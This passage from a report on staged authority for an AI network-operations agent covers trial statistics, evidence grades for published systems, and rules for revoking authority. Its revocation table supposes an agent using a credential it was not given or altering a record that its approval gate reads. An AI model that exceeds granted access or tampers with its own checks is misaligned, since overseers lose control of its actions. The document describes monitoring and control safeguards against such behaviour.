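The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 trials are 30 old incidents replayed ten times each, and the agent always answers the same incident the same way, the team has only 30 useful trials and the failure rate could be as high as 9.5%. Pooling different types of fault also reduces the number of useful trials for each type. If the agent handles 250 packet-loss faults and 50 routing faults without a failure, its failure rate on routing faults could still be as high as 5.8%.

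The right number of trials depends on how much harm a failure could do. Suppose a mistaken request to resend routes loses one store-minute, and the agent makes one resend request a day. A 9.5% failure rate would then lose about 0.1 store-minutes a day, so thirty trials may be enough. A failed restart could close a store's tills for 80 minutes, so the same failure rate would be unacceptable.

### What tests of existing systems have shown

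If published systems had a record of safe changes, the retailer could rely partly on that. Zhao and colleagues examined this by grading the evidence for each system from E0 to E4:

| Grade | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A design or proposal | Whether it works at all |
| E1 | A benchmark, including deliberately injected faults | How the system copes with faults that arise naturally |
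| E2 | Replay of real incidents | How it does without the benefit of hindsight |
| E3 | A user study, a trial without authority to act, or a component in live use | Whether outcomes improved |
| E4 | A controlled comparison in production that measures recovery and side effects | How well the result carries over to other systems and actions |

The grade applies only to the part that researchers tested. A data collector that runs in production does not raise the grade of a diagnosis that they tested offline.

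Only two of the 22 systems in their audit can change anything. The audit found no systems that had been tested at the level between investigating and acting alone, where the agent carries out a change that a person has approved. Twelve systems have E3 evidence, but most of it concerns advice or investigation.

Of these systems, only STRATUS and Nissist make changes. STRATUS has only benchmark evidence. Nissist works from troubleshooting guides, runs the actions its tooling supports, and leaves the rest to engineers. Its E3 grade comes from a study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents, which did not analyze rollback. Neither system has controlled evidence of outcomes in production.

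Bilal and colleagues found much the same in a separate survey. Of their 13 operational systems, one only reads and summarises, seven investigate with tools, and five propose changes or carry them out within limits. Four of those five ran only in controlled settings such as testbeds. None of the 13 was tested on the whole chain of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback. The count of five is higher than Zhao and colleagues' two partly because it includes systems that only draft changes. Both counts are small, and Bilal and colleagues did not have two people code each system independently. Both surveys ended in August 2026, too early to include results from the AWS agent's new ability to make changes.

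The only E4 result that Zhao and colleagues found comes from Narya, an older system without a language model. Narya predicts failures in a cloud service and takes preventive steps to protect virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. Its developers ran nine experiments in production and measured outcomes over fifteen months. Zhao and colleagues attribute the strength of this evidence to Narya's narrow set of actions and safety conditions. This supports using a short list of approved actions, since a team can measure their effects properly. The result is little evidence of whether a language model would choose well among them.

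The retailer can collect its own E4 evidence in the fifth stage. For each fault that qualifies for the one approved action, a computer decides at random whether the agent or an engineer handles it. The team then compares recovery times and side effects. Without random assignment, the agent might look better only because engineers had kept the difficult stores for themselves.

### When to widen, narrow or revoke authority

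Before the approvers allow another action, Zhao and colleagues would have them answer six questions:

1. Which systems and time periods does the evidence behind each claim cover?
2. Which tools can the agent call?
3. Which of those calls change something?
4. How does the agent express uncertainty or decline to answer?
5. What confirms recovery, and what triggers a rollback?
6. Which stage of testing supports the authority it would receive?

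They want the answers in a form that software can read, because permissions, tools and ownership change faster than prompts do. A good record applies only to the conditions in which the agent earned it. If the readings the agent receives change, or it attempts more unsupported actions, they would return it to running without authority until it passes the tests again.

The retailer makes it easy to reduce authority and hard to increase it:

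| Event | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The agent passes the tests for one more action | Add that action, in 20 stores first | All three approvers |
| The supplier changes the model, or the team changes a prompt or tool | Return to replay, then to running without authority | Automatic |
| A source of required readings changes | Suspend the actions that depend on it | Automatic |
| Gate refusals or escalations rise | Find the cause and narrow the domain if necessary | Head of network operations |
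| A change does harm | Suspend that action in every store | Any network engineer on duty |
| The agent uses a credential it was not given, or alters a record that the gate reads | Revoke all authority, including read access | Any network engineer on duty; all three approvers to restore it |
| The review date passes | Refuse all changes | Automatic |

Some products adjust an agent's authority continuously. Wu describes a trust score that rises while an agent follows policy and falls quickly when it violates a rule, and the agent's permissions change with the score. Reducing permissions this way is sensible, but raising them would let an agent gain authority over rare, dangerous faults through months of good behaviour on easy ones, without anyone deciding that it should. The retailer would therefore use such a score only to reduce authority.

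A slow decline is harder to notice than a violation because, as Wu points out, an agent's performance can drift without any single failure. The network team therefore replays the same set of old incidents every month, adding each newly confirmed fault to it. If the agent's failure rate has risen to 5%, a set of 30 independent cases has a 79% chance of showing at least one failure. A smaller decline could take several months to show up.

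The three approvers review the whole document every quarter. The head of network operations brings the error rates, and an engineer from another team reads 20 cases chosen at random, including some in which nothing seemed to go wrong. The approvers also look for stop conditions that have not triggered all year. Such a condition may be unnecessary or broken, and the team has to trigger it deliberately to find out.
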